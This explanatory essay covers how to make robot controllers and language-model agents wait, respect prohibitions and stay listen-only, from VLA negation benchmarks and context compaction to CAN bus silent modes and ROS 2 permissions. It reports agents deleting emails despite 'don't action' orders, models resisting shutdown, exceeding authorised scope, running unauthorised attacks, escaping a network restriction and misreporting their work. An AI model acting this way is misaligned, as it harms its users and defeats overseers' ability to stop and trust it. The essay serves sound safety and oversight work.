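Once the interlock has opened, the VLA can act for minutes on a single command. An expiry time limits how long, but until the command expires, nothing checks whether the robot is still doing what the operator asked. As a direction for research, Jang and colleagues propose that the model output, for every input, what it is about to do and whether it should start, and derive its actions from that output. They haven't built this. An explicit "start" output would give an interlock something better to check than the presence of text, although a learned output can also be wrong.

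People don't like waiting for robots, so there is also pressure to let them move sooner. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) describes a module that lets a robot start before the operator has finished speaking. The module estimates which part of the scene the words so far refer to and when they are enough to act on. On a real arm, it reduced the average time per task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. With a module like this, an interlock that checks for text would have to let the robot move on an unfinished sentence. An order such as "hand me a tool, but not the knife" would be hard to handle because "hand me a tool" already sounds complete.

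### Any tool except the knife

An order like that is a partial prohibition, which tells the robot to act but forbids one of the possible actions. VLAs have trouble even with prohibitions that make no difference to the task. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took simulated tasks and added a clause with "not" or "don't" about an irrelevant object. The success rate of a fine-tuned $\pi_0$ (one with further training on the relevant robot data) fell from 46.5% to 22.2%, and its gripper approached the correct object in 71.9% of episodes, down from 95.9%. Another model, Magma, dropped from 27.7% to 14.2%, while SpatialVLA stayed at 22.9%. Training $\pi_0$ on reworded instructions raised its scores overall, but adding the clause still lowered its score by 22 percentage points.

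Fang and colleagues also asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model that $\pi_0$ was built on, text questions about instructions and objects. It showed considerable understanding before robot training, which suggests that a model loses some of this ability when it learns to produce movements.

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in which the robot has to understand the prohibition to succeed. Their simulated benchmark, NegaBench, has ten scenarios with instructions such as "pick up the drink that is not red" and "place any food except the chips on the plate". An episode succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion.

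After ordinary training, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 92.77% of episodes with positive instructions but in only 2.60% with negated ones. If a robot is told to get the drink that isn't red and picks at random between a red drink and another one, it should succeed about half the time. A score near zero suggests that the robot goes for whatever the sentence names, so telling it not to pick up a knife may make it more likely to pick it up.

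### How NegaAlign works

Li and colleagues developed a method called NegaAlign to correct this without new demonstrations. It has four steps:

1. *Pair the sentences.* For each negated instruction, a person writes down a positive one that satisfies it and another that it forbids. "The drink that is not red" goes with "the drink that is green" and against "the drink that is red".
2. *Add small layers.* These go into the part of the VLA that processes images and text, and they adjust the model's internal representation of the instruction.
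3. *Align what the model sees.* For the same image, training pushes the model's visual features under the negated sentence towards those that an unmodified copy produces for the permitted sentence. It concentrates on the parts of the image where the permitted and forbidden sentences differ most.
4. *Freeze everything else.* The part of the VLA that generates movements doesn't change.

The adjustment to each piece of text, or *token*, has the form

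$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + m_t\, g\, \Delta h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the representation of token $t$ and $\Delta h_t$ is the learned correction. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the instruction and 0 for all others. The gate $g$ learns to be close to 1 for negated sentences and close to 0 for positive ones, so that ordinary instructions pass through almost unchanged.

The third step came out of an experiment on how words influence movement. When Li and colleagues stopped the action part of the model from reading the text directly, the model could still distinguish permitted from forbidden instructions. When they stopped the image part from reading the text, the difference between the resulting movements almost disappeared. The words mainly affect how the model processes the picture, which then guides the arm, so correcting the text alone achieves little. Without the visual alignment, success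 on negated instructions was only 21.35%. With the alignment but without the gated layers, it rose to 86.65%, while success on positive instructions fell to 40.52%.

With both parts in place, NegaAlign came close to the results of training on demonstrations of negated instructions:

| Model | Ordinary training | NegaAlign | Training with negated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.60% | 88.45% | 88.60% |
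| $\pi_0$ | 15.40% | 63.30% | 71.25% |
| GR00T | 1.05% | 57.75% | 68.85% |

This extra training took 4.6 hours for $\pi_{0.5}$, while training on positive and negated demonstrations together took 179.9 hours. Success on positive instructions hardly changed.

Li and colleagues also tried having a separate model rewrite each order in positive terms before $\pi_{0.5}$ received it. This reached 55.70%. Some rewrites were good, such as "pick up the green drink" for an order to pick up the drink that is not red. But "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate", which dropped the prohibition on the chips.

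### How far the NegaAlign result goes

The 88.45% can't be compared directly with the 22.2% that Fang and colleagues measured, because they used another model and other scenes, and their negated clause didn't change which object was correct. The fairer comparison is within NegaBench, where the same $\pi_{0.5}$ improved by almost 86 percentage points. But the method's developers also built the benchmark, and no independent results on it are available for comparison.

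The benchmark also tests a narrow skill. The training included a set of paired sentences for each of the benchmark's 13 negated instructions. The positions of objects varied, but the model had already learned the permitted alternative for each instruction. This skill is useful in a workshop with a fixed list of prohibitions, but the benchmark doesn't show that the model would understand a new one.

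There is some evidence from outside simulation, on a real arm with five household tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ obeyed negated instructions in 31 of 250 trials before NegaAlign and in 222 afterwards. When asked to put a bowl other than the stainless-steel one in the microwave, it never succeeded before NegaAlign but succeeded in 48 of 50 trials afterwards. It could still handle the forbidden objects when an instruction asked for them, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid them. Each of the five negated instructions again had its own set of paired sentences in the training.

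NegaAlign is harder to apply to an order to do nothing. Each of its prohibitions leaves the robot something else to do, and the method steers the model towards that alternative. The robot moves in every demonstration, so none of them shows an alternative for "Don't move". Developers would first have to add examples of stillness, which risks the drift that Jang and colleagues found.

The weakest result on the real arm was for the command "hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife", which failed in 13 of 50 trials even after NegaAlign. The count doesn't distinguish between handing over the knife and dropping the spoon. Until someone counts these failures separately, the operator should put the knife out of the robot's reach before giving the order.

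## Telling a language-model agent to wait

A language-model agent that sends subtasks to a VLA can wait by sending none, as long as the robot's software then commands a hold, because a VLA tends to move even without an instruction. Long waits are harder. An order such as "leave joint 4 alone until I tell you" may have to last all afternoon, while the agent takes in hundreds of sensor reports and plans other work. By then the order may have dropped out of the text the agent works from, or the agent may put its task ahead of the order even though the order is still in the text.

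### Context compaction

A language model keeps no record of a conversation between calls, so the agent software sends it the history each time, including the operator's messages, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its actions. This text is the *context*. Its maximum length is the *context window*, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words).

When the history nears the limit of the context window, the software usually has a model summarize the history and then replaces it with the summary, a process called *context compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, say compaction usually starts at 90% to 95% of the window.

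Suppose the agent on the reassembled arm is calibrating the joints, and a technician has told it to leave joint 4 alone. After compaction, its context might read "Calibrating the arm. Joints 1 to 3 done. Joints 4 to 6 still to do." Nothing in this summary is false, but it omits the technician's instruction, so an agent that continues from it will move joint 4.

### The OpenClaw case

Something like this seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and calendars. According to her post as quoted by Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails.

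A screenshot that Willison describes shows Meta's safety director trying to stop an OpenClaw agent that had access to her email. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to delete them.

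According to Yue, the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She was not entirely sure of this. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. The compaction summary the agent continued from would help settle the question. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, responded to the case by calling for an end-to-end audit to reveal what went wrong and who was responsible.

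Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because by Yue's account it had already happened when she typed them. The agent's software, OpenClaw, may be part of the reason. It aborts a run when it recognises certain phrases as stop commands. The release notes for test version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but they suggest that two of her three messages had previously reached the model as ordinary text, if they reached it at all.

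The new phrases work only if they stand alone, so "stop, those are the wrong ones" may still not stop the agent. Anyone who relies on a typed stop should find out exactly which words the software acts on and test them while the agent is busy. Restricting the agent's access would have been safer still, since with read-only credentials it could have suggested deletions but not carried them out.

### How often instructions disappear

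In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but had been ordered not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The compaction summary kept the order in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the order was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). This supports Yue's diagnosis by showing that compaction can produce the behaviour, though it can't show what happened on her computer.

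The problem occurs in more than one model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents based on seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. With the full history in the context, no agent broke a rule. After the history had been compacted into a summary once, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes. In a sample of 81 episodes, the rate was 40% when the summary had left out the rule and zero when it had kept it.

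Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made violations more common. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have already learned to respect many general norms in training, so they can do without the reminder. No model could know a local rule like "Leave joint 4 alone" from training, so it probably belongs with the organisation-specific rules.

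A model that preserves rules well in its own summaries can still break them when another model writes the summaries. In Chen's tests, an agent based on GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summary, and in 53% when a DeepSeek model did. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries therefore needs to test the whole agent again.

Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent, then checked which ones survived the next compaction, when the session was summarized. Overall, 81% did. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

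Their explanation is that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and a prohibition isn't needed for that. An agent can also recover a lost instruction about what to build from its half-finished files, but a prohibition often exists only in the context. Likewise, the arm's sensors would show that joint 4 hasn't been calibrated, but not that somebody has put it off limits.

Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out 0.9 rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software prompted the models to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The lost rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first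 summary.

These studies disagree about how many instructions summaries keep. Wang and colleagues found an average of 17%, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. They placed one instruction at the start of a very long context, often assembled from separate conversations, and mostly used smaller models to write the summaries. But even with 126 real constraints from software projects, no summariser in their tests kept more than 28.6%. The figures depend too much on the model, the prompt and the length of the history to predict a rate for a robot's agent, and all three studies used software agents.

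### Keeping the instruction in the context

The obvious remedy is to exempt standing orders from summarization. Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, stores each rule separately and restores it word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test, the agents also completed 99% of the permitted actions, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything. Pinning requires a rule that someone can state as a sentence.

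Wang and colleagues automated the collection of such rules. A small model reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the instructions. When asked to choose between an action that obeyed the instruction and one that didn't, the models chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

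Where the operator puts an order makes a difference too. Chen delivered the same rules in four ways and measured how much compaction raised violations:

| Where the rule stood | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Operator's instruction in the conversation | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

The *system message* is text that a developer places before the conversation, and some agent software leaves it intact during compaction. A technician usually types instructions into the conversation instead, which was the worst place for them in this test.

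Keeping an order in the context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the order in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

### The off-switch game

An agent might disregard an order it still has because acting looks more valuable than waiting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) analysed this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the machine off. The action has a value $U$ to the person, and switching off has a value of zero. The machine knows only how likely each possible value of $U$ is.

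A person who always judges correctly allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting for that person is never worse than the better of the machine's other two choices:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

A machine that is uncertain what people want, and whose only goal is to provide it, has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine is certain that its action is good, because the person's decision about whether to switch it off then gives it no new information. The reason can also disappear if the person makes mistakes.

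Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The table compares acting immediately, deferring to a perfect judge, and deferring to a judge who is wrong 10% of the time.

| Choice | Contribution if the action is good | Contribution if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 9 | 0 | 9 |
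| Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05 | 8.05 |

A machine that maximises expected value would ask the perfect judge but not the fallible one. Of the 0.95 difference between 9 and 8.05, 0.9 comes from good actions that the judge wrongly stops and 0.05 from bad actions that it wrongly allows. If the judge errs at a rate $e$, asking is worth $9(1-e) - 0.5e$, which exceeds 8.5 only when $e$ is below about 5.3%.

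The result changes with the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −5, acting at once is worth −1, while asking the same fallible judge is worth 7.1. If the stakes stay at their original values but the machine is 99% confident that the action is good, asking is worthwhile only if the judge errs less than about 0.5% of the time. At the original stakes and confidence, a delay that lowers the payoff by 0.5 cancels the whole benefit of asking even a perfect judge.

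These numbers are the machine's own estimates and may be wrong. If the true chance of a good outcome is 0.6, acting at once is worth 4 and asking the fallible judge is worth 5.2, but a machine that believes the chance is 0.9 will still act at once. This error is especially dangerous when the machine has been told to wait, because the operator may have a reason the machine can't detect, such as a technician's hand inside a joint.

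Language-model agents don't usually do such calculations before they act, so the game can't predict how often one will disobey. But it shows that a machine can have an incentive to ignore a person without wanting to survive or do harm, if it values the task and regards the person as an unreliable judge of it.

### Shutdown orders and ambiguous instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time to finish a simple task, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

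Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed earlier results from Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, to unclear instructions. In its version of the experiment, a model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message said that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The model then had two orders from the same user, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and no instruction about which took priority.

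The researchers changed the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown order arrives only after the task is finished | 100% |

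Any step other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early, so the first row doesn't mean that the model resisted the shutdown in 93% of episodes. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also stopped resisting when the instructions set a clear priority.

Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment offers little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though it doesn't rule one out. A commenter on the post objected that the model may still have reasoned that staying on would help it finish its task, and merely given more weight to the explicit instruction. On this view, developers would have to foresee and forbid each harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay on.

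A 100% rate over 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work in other settings, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in Google DeepMind's own experiment. The model also often generated speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and there might be less reason for this when a model is running a real robot.

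The later results support part of the reply. Schlatter and colleagues found that behaviour did depend on how strong and clear the instruction was, but an explicit instruction was not enough for every model. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system message. This is a problem for anyone who wants an order to last, because in Chen's tests rules survived compaction best in the system message. A developer may therefore need to put the order in both the system message and the user message, and test the combination.

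Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes one small test on a robot dog, which a language model controlled as it patrolled a room. When the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate on the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

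The practical advice for an operator is the same whichever explanation is right. The instruction "Calibrate the arm, but wait if I tell you to" leaves open whether the agent may finish the joint it is working on. Saying "An order to wait overrides the calibration, even if the calibration then fails" removes that ambiguity, and is worth doing because it takes no extra effort. The robot also needs a stop that works if the agent disregards the order.

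### Keeping to an authorised scope

Waiting for permission is part of a broader requirement to do only what the operator has authorised. If the arm's agent has permission only to calibrate joint 2 but also drives the base to a brighter spot to help its camera see, it has exceeded its *scope*, even if the calibration succeeds.

Recent models still have trouble with this. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*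 adds that it sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

It was also less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. On a robot, this would undermine the simplest way to check whether an agent is waiting, which is to ask it. Joint sensors and a log that the agent can't edit are better evidence.

The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The off-switch game suggests why. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle finishes less work, so training that rewards finished work may discourage it from asking. But OpenAI has not yet established what caused the decline, and these news reports give no failure rates.

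GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release, also went beyond its authorisation in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) that nobody had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because a weaker model may attempt the same attack and fail. Either way, an operator can't assume that a more capable model will stay within its scope more reliably.

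Monitoring can catch an agent that leaves its scope, but something still has to stop it. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A robot arm can injure someone in less than a second, so its alarm has to stop the arm directly.

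## Enforcing listen-only from outside the controller

Operators often want a device to observe a robot without affecting it. A technician may connect a diagnostic laptop to the reassembled arm to record its messages, or let a language-model agent study the sensor readings for a week before trusting it to send commands. A laptop or agent that has been told to send nothing is still able to send, so it is safer to make it physically or technically able only to receive.

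On many robots, the arm's motor drives share a *CAN bus* (Controller Area Network), a type of wiring that is standard in vehicles and common in industrial automation. A device on a CAN bus normally sends something every time it receives a message, so it can still transmit even if its program never tells it to.

### Dominant and recessive bits

Bosch's *CAN Specification 2.0* (1991) defines two values for a bit on the bus, *dominant* (usually 0) and *recessive* (usually 1). If one device sends a dominant bit while all the others send recessive ones, every device reads a dominant bit. Similarly, the stop sign in a passenger bus lights up when one person presses the button, even if nobody else does.

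Devices send messages in *frames* that carry up to eight bytes of data. Each frame starts with an identifier, which describes what the data mean but not who sent them. The drive for joint 2 therefore acts on any frame with the identifier for joint 2 setpoints, whether it came from the arm's controller or from a laptop left connected by mistake. Because the drive can't check the sender, there is good reason to stop the laptop itself from transmitting.

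The identifier also sets the frame's priority. If two devices start sending at the same moment, each compares the bits it sends with the bits on the bus. A device that sends a recessive bit but reads a dominant one stops sending and waits until the bus is free. So a laptop that sends harmless status reports with a high-priority identifier can still delay the joint setpoints.

### Why an ordinary receiver is never silent

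Near the end of each frame, the sender leaves one recessive bit called the *acknowledgement slot*. Every device that received the frame without an error overwrites this bit with a dominant one. If the sender reads a dominant bit there, at least one device has received the frame.

The acknowledgement doesn't identify the device that sent it. As HMS Networks (2022) explains, a CAN controller also acknowledges messages meant for other devices, so a laptop with an ordinary interface can hide a fault. Suppose a technician connects the arm's controller to a single drive on a workbench, and the drive's connector is loose. The arm's controller should report that no device is acknowledging its messages. But if the laptop is on the same bus, it acknowledges all of them, and the arm's controller detects no fault.

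An ordinary receiver can also destroy frames. Senders insert an opposite bit after every five equal bits in the main part of a frame, so six equal bits in a row there indicate an error. A receiver that detects an error sends six dominant bits, called an *error flag*, which break this rule. Every device on the bus then discards the frame, and the sender transmits it again.

A faulty receiver could block the bus forever in this way, so every CAN device keeps two error counters, one for sending and one for receiving. When either reaches 128, the device becomes *error-passive*. It can still send and receive, but its error flags consist of recessive bits, which can't overwrite another device's frame. If the sending counter reaches 256, the device goes *bus-off* and has to stay off the bus until it recovers.

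Suppose the laptop wrongly detects an error in every frame and is always the first device to flag it. Under Bosch's rules, each frame adds 9 to the laptop's receive counter, 1 for the error and 8 for flagging it first, and adds 8 to the sender's transmit counter. After 15 frames the laptop has reached 135 and become error-passive, while the sender, at 120, is still below the threshold. The rules limit the damage, but the laptop has still destroyed 15 frames when it was only supposed to receive.

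### Bus monitoring mode

Most CAN controllers have a mode that suppresses all of this. (In this context a "CAN controller" is the small circuit that sends and receives frames, not the controller that moves the robot.) Manufacturers call it listen-only, silent or bus monitoring mode. Microchip's *Bus Monitoring Mode* and the company's related manual pages describe one version, which works as follows:

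1. *Pause.* Software sets a bit called INIT, which stops all traffic to and from the bus. The CAN controller's output stays recessive.
2. *Set the mode.* Software opens the protected settings and sets the control bit MON to 1.
3. *Rejoin.* Software clears INIT. The CAN controller waits for 11 recessive bits in a row, which indicate an idle bus, and then begins to receive.
4. *Reroute dominant bits.* When the protocol calls for a dominant bit, such as an acknowledgement or an error flag, the CAN controller feeds that bit back to its own input. Its internal logic reads a dominant bit while the bus itself stays recessive.
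5. *Block requests.* The register that lists frames waiting for transmission stays in its reset state, so an order to send a frame never starts a transmission.

The rerouting is needed because a CAN device reads back every bit it sends. If it sent a dominant acknowledgement and read a recessive bit, it would count an error. Rerouting lets the logic run as usual without sending anything onto the bus. Texas Instruments (2017) describes the same method for a different chip, where the control bit is called SILENT.

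### Two devices on a bus

A silent device causes problems when it is the only receiver. The sender transmits a frame, reads a recessive bit in the acknowledgement slot, treats the transmission as failed and sends the frame again.

Each failure adds 8 to the sender's transmit counter, so the counter reaches the error-passive limit after 128/8 = 16 failures. Another 16 would take it to 256 and switch the sender off. But Bosch's specification makes an exception here. If a sender is already error-passive and its only problem is a missing acknowledgement, the counter doesn't change. After $n$ failures in a row from a clean start, the counter therefore stands at

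$$T(n) = \min(8n,\ 128),$$

and the sender never goes bus-off. It repeats the frame until another device acknowledges it or somebody intervenes.

The chip makers' documents match this arithmetic. Texas Instruments' *Minimum Number of Nodes Required* (2021) states that the counter rises to 128 and stops, and that the device keeps sending the same frame forever. National Instruments' *Error Passive State* gives the same rule and adds that a device with no cable attached also behaves this way.

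CSS Electronics' *CAN Bus Errors Explained* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company connected three of its own CAN loggers. One sent a frame every 500 milliseconds, another acknowledged it, and the third recorded in silent mode. When the company removed the acknowledging logger, the silent one recorded 16 error flags. The sender then became error-passive and kept repeating one frame, and the silent logger went on recording the copies. This is a single demonstration by a vendor, but the result matches the specification, including the exact number of flags.

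The repetition is fast. A frame with eight bytes of data takes 100 bits up to and including the acknowledgement slot, without counting the inserted ones. The recessive error flag, the gap after it and the extra wait that the protocol imposes on an error-passive sender add another 25. On a bus that carries 500,000 bits a second, that makes

$$\frac{500{,}000}{100 + 25} = 4{,}000$$

attempts a second. The first 16 failures take less than four milliseconds, so the sender is error-passive long before anyone looks at a screen.

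The silent device can mistake the copies for new messages. A normal frame ends in a run of recessive bits, and a failed attempt by an error-passive sender looks just as complete to the receiver because its error flag is also recessive. Listen-only restricts only what a device sends, so a drive in that mode could still carry out a relative command such as "turn by one degree" thousands of times.

National Instruments warns that the built-in CAN port on its CompactRIO computers can't receive any frames in listen-only mode if no other device acknowledges them, and gets bit errors instead. A likely reason is that the port doesn't reroute its acknowledgement internally, so when it sends one, it reads back a recessive bit and rejects the frame.

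The remedy is to keep at least one ordinary receiver on the bus. On the fully assembled arm, the six drives acknowledge every frame, so the technician can silence the laptop without side effects. The problem appears on the workbench, where the bus has only the controller and the laptop, and silencing the laptop leaves nothing to acknowledge the controller's frames. If another device then joins the bus, each successful frame lowers the sender's error counter by 1. A sender that transmits twice a second needs 64 seconds to get from 128 back to zero.

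### A bit that software can clear

Bus monitoring mode is reliable only while the MON bit stays at 1. Microchip's *MCAN CC Control Register* lists the bit as write-protected "against '1'", so software has to pause the CAN controller and open the protected settings to switch the mode on. Software can switch the mode off without these steps, since Microchip says the bit "may be cleared at any time". This suits a chip maker who doesn't want a stray write to cut a working device off from the bus, but an operator who wants the device to stay silent needs protection against switching the mode off.

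The MON bit also returns to 0 when the chip resets. INIT returns to 1, so the CAN controller sends nothing until the start-up software clears INIT. The device then becomes an ordinary member of the bus, unless the software has set MON first. National Instruments' listen-only setting is off by default too. Software can change it only while the interface is stopped, which makes an accidental change less likely but doesn't prevent a deliberate one.

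Operating systems also add checks, but these can have gaps. In a Linux kernel patch titled *can: skb: drop tx skb if in listen only mode*, Mailhol (2022) pointed out that a program could hand frames directly to a CAN driver even when the interface was in listen-only mode, and he proposed that the kernel discard them. In *drop skb in xmit if device is in listen only mode*, Kleine-Budde (2025) noticed that three drivers still called a function that didn't check for the mode, and he applied the fixes within a week (patchwork-bot, 2025). The missing check doesn't mean that frames reached the bus, because a chip in bus monitoring mode would block them anyway, but an operator who relied on the driver alone would not have been protected.

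A stronger measure acts on the *transceiver*, the chip that turns the CAN controller's signals into voltages on the wires. Many transceivers have a pin that disables the transmitter but leaves the receiver working. NXP's *TJA1051* (2011), a data sheet for one such transceiver, suggests using this pin to stop a faulty CAN controller from disrupting the whole network. Texas Instruments' *Silent Mode* describes the same function on another transceiver.

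How much this helps depends on what the pin is connected to. If the device's processor controls the pin, software can clear it just as it can clear the MON bit. If the pin is connected to a key switch on the housing, software can't change it, and the technician can take the key away.

Silencing the transceiver leaves the CAN controller in normal mode, so a single order to transmit can leave the device unable to receive. Bus monitoring mode avoids this. When software orders a transmission, the CAN controller sends a dominant start bit and reads back a recessive one. This is a bit error rather than a missing acknowledgement, so the exception that stops the transmit error counter at 128 doesn't apply. After at most 32 attempts, the counter reaches 256 and the CAN controller goes bus-off. On Microchip's version, going bus-off also stops reception until software restarts the CAN controller.

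The strongest version has no switch. Wallengren (2023) describes a four-channel USB interface made by Kvaser that is permanently silent because of its internal wiring. It can't send data frames, error frames or acknowledgements, and no program on the attached computer can change that. Kvaser sells it to developers of autonomous and safety-critical systems, partly to keep out hackers who might reach the bus through the computer. These are the maker's claims, but a buyer can test them in a few minutes. The drawback is that a technician who later wants to send a command must buy and connect another interface.

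For the reassembled arm, the MON bit is good enough for a laptop that a technician is watching during a short recording, but not for a computer running a language-model agent with permission to change system settings. The agent might restart the interface for an innocent reason, such as fixing a gap in the recording, and thereby take it out of listen-only mode.

### Subscribing without publishing in ROS 2

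Many programs on a ROS 2 robot exchange messages over named channels called *topics* and never access the CAN bus. By default, any program on the network can both publish on topics and subscribe to them.

ROS 2 has optional security features that can make a program listen-only. An administrator gives the program a certificate and a signed permissions file. The file lists the topics the program may publish on and those it may subscribe to, and a default of "deny" blocks all others. For a logging program, the administrator would allow subscriptions to the joint readings and camera images and leave the publish list empty.

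The other programs check these permissions as well. If somebody alters the logger to ignore its own permissions file, the arm's controller should still reject its messages, provided the robot-wide settings turn on access control for that topic. This puts the enforcement outside the program it restricts. Editing the file doesn't help an attacker either, because the edit breaks the signature.

Three mistakes can undo this. An administrator may copy the signing key onto the robot along with the certificates, and anyone who can read the key can then sign a new permissions file. A start-up script may omit the environment variable that turns security on, since ROS 2 leaves it off by default. Or the script may turn security on in "permissive" mode, which lets a program whose security files are missing start without security. An operator who wants permissions to still apply after a restart needs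 the "enforce" setting, which prevents such a program from starting.

A subscriber also sends traffic on the network. Its computer announces itself so that other programs can find it, and if the topic uses reliable delivery, the subscriber confirms what it has received, as a receiver on a CAN bus does. With some settings, a slow subscriber can hold up the publisher. The permissions restrict which messages the program can publish, which is what the operator cares about for most purposes. But they also have to cover *services*, which are requests that one program sends to another. Otherwise, a logger that can't publish a speed command might still be able to call a service named "start mission", so it wouldn't really be listen-only.

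### Inactive nodes

ROS 2 also offers a similar but weaker measure. A programmer can build a program as a *lifecycle node*, which has states such as "unconfigured", "inactive" and "active". In the C++ library, the node's lifecycle publishers discard their messages while the node is inactive.

Making a node inactive is useful for starting a robot in a fixed order, for instance to make sure that the cameras work before the planner begins, but it is closer to an instruction than to enforcement. The check is in the node's own code, and an ordinary publisher in the same program keeps publishing regardless of the node's state. The node can request its own activation, and so can any other program on the network unless security permissions prevent it. After a restart the node begins as unconfigured, but many start-up scripts activate every node automatically.

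### One-way links

A *data diode* is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It usually consists of an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no password or software fault can reverse the link.

The diode has to point towards the device that should only receive. If the arm is in a workshop and the agent that studies its readings runs in a data centre, the light source belongs on the workshop's side. If an installer swaps the ends, the agent can send commands but gets no readings.

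One-way links have the same problem as the two-device CAN bus, because most network software relies on replies. An ordinary file transfer, for example, fails without acknowledgements. The sender therefore has to send data without waiting and number its messages so that the receiver can detect gaps. It can also send each message several times. If the link loses 1% of messages independently, sending three copies reduces the loss to one message in a million, though a fault lasting a second would block all three.

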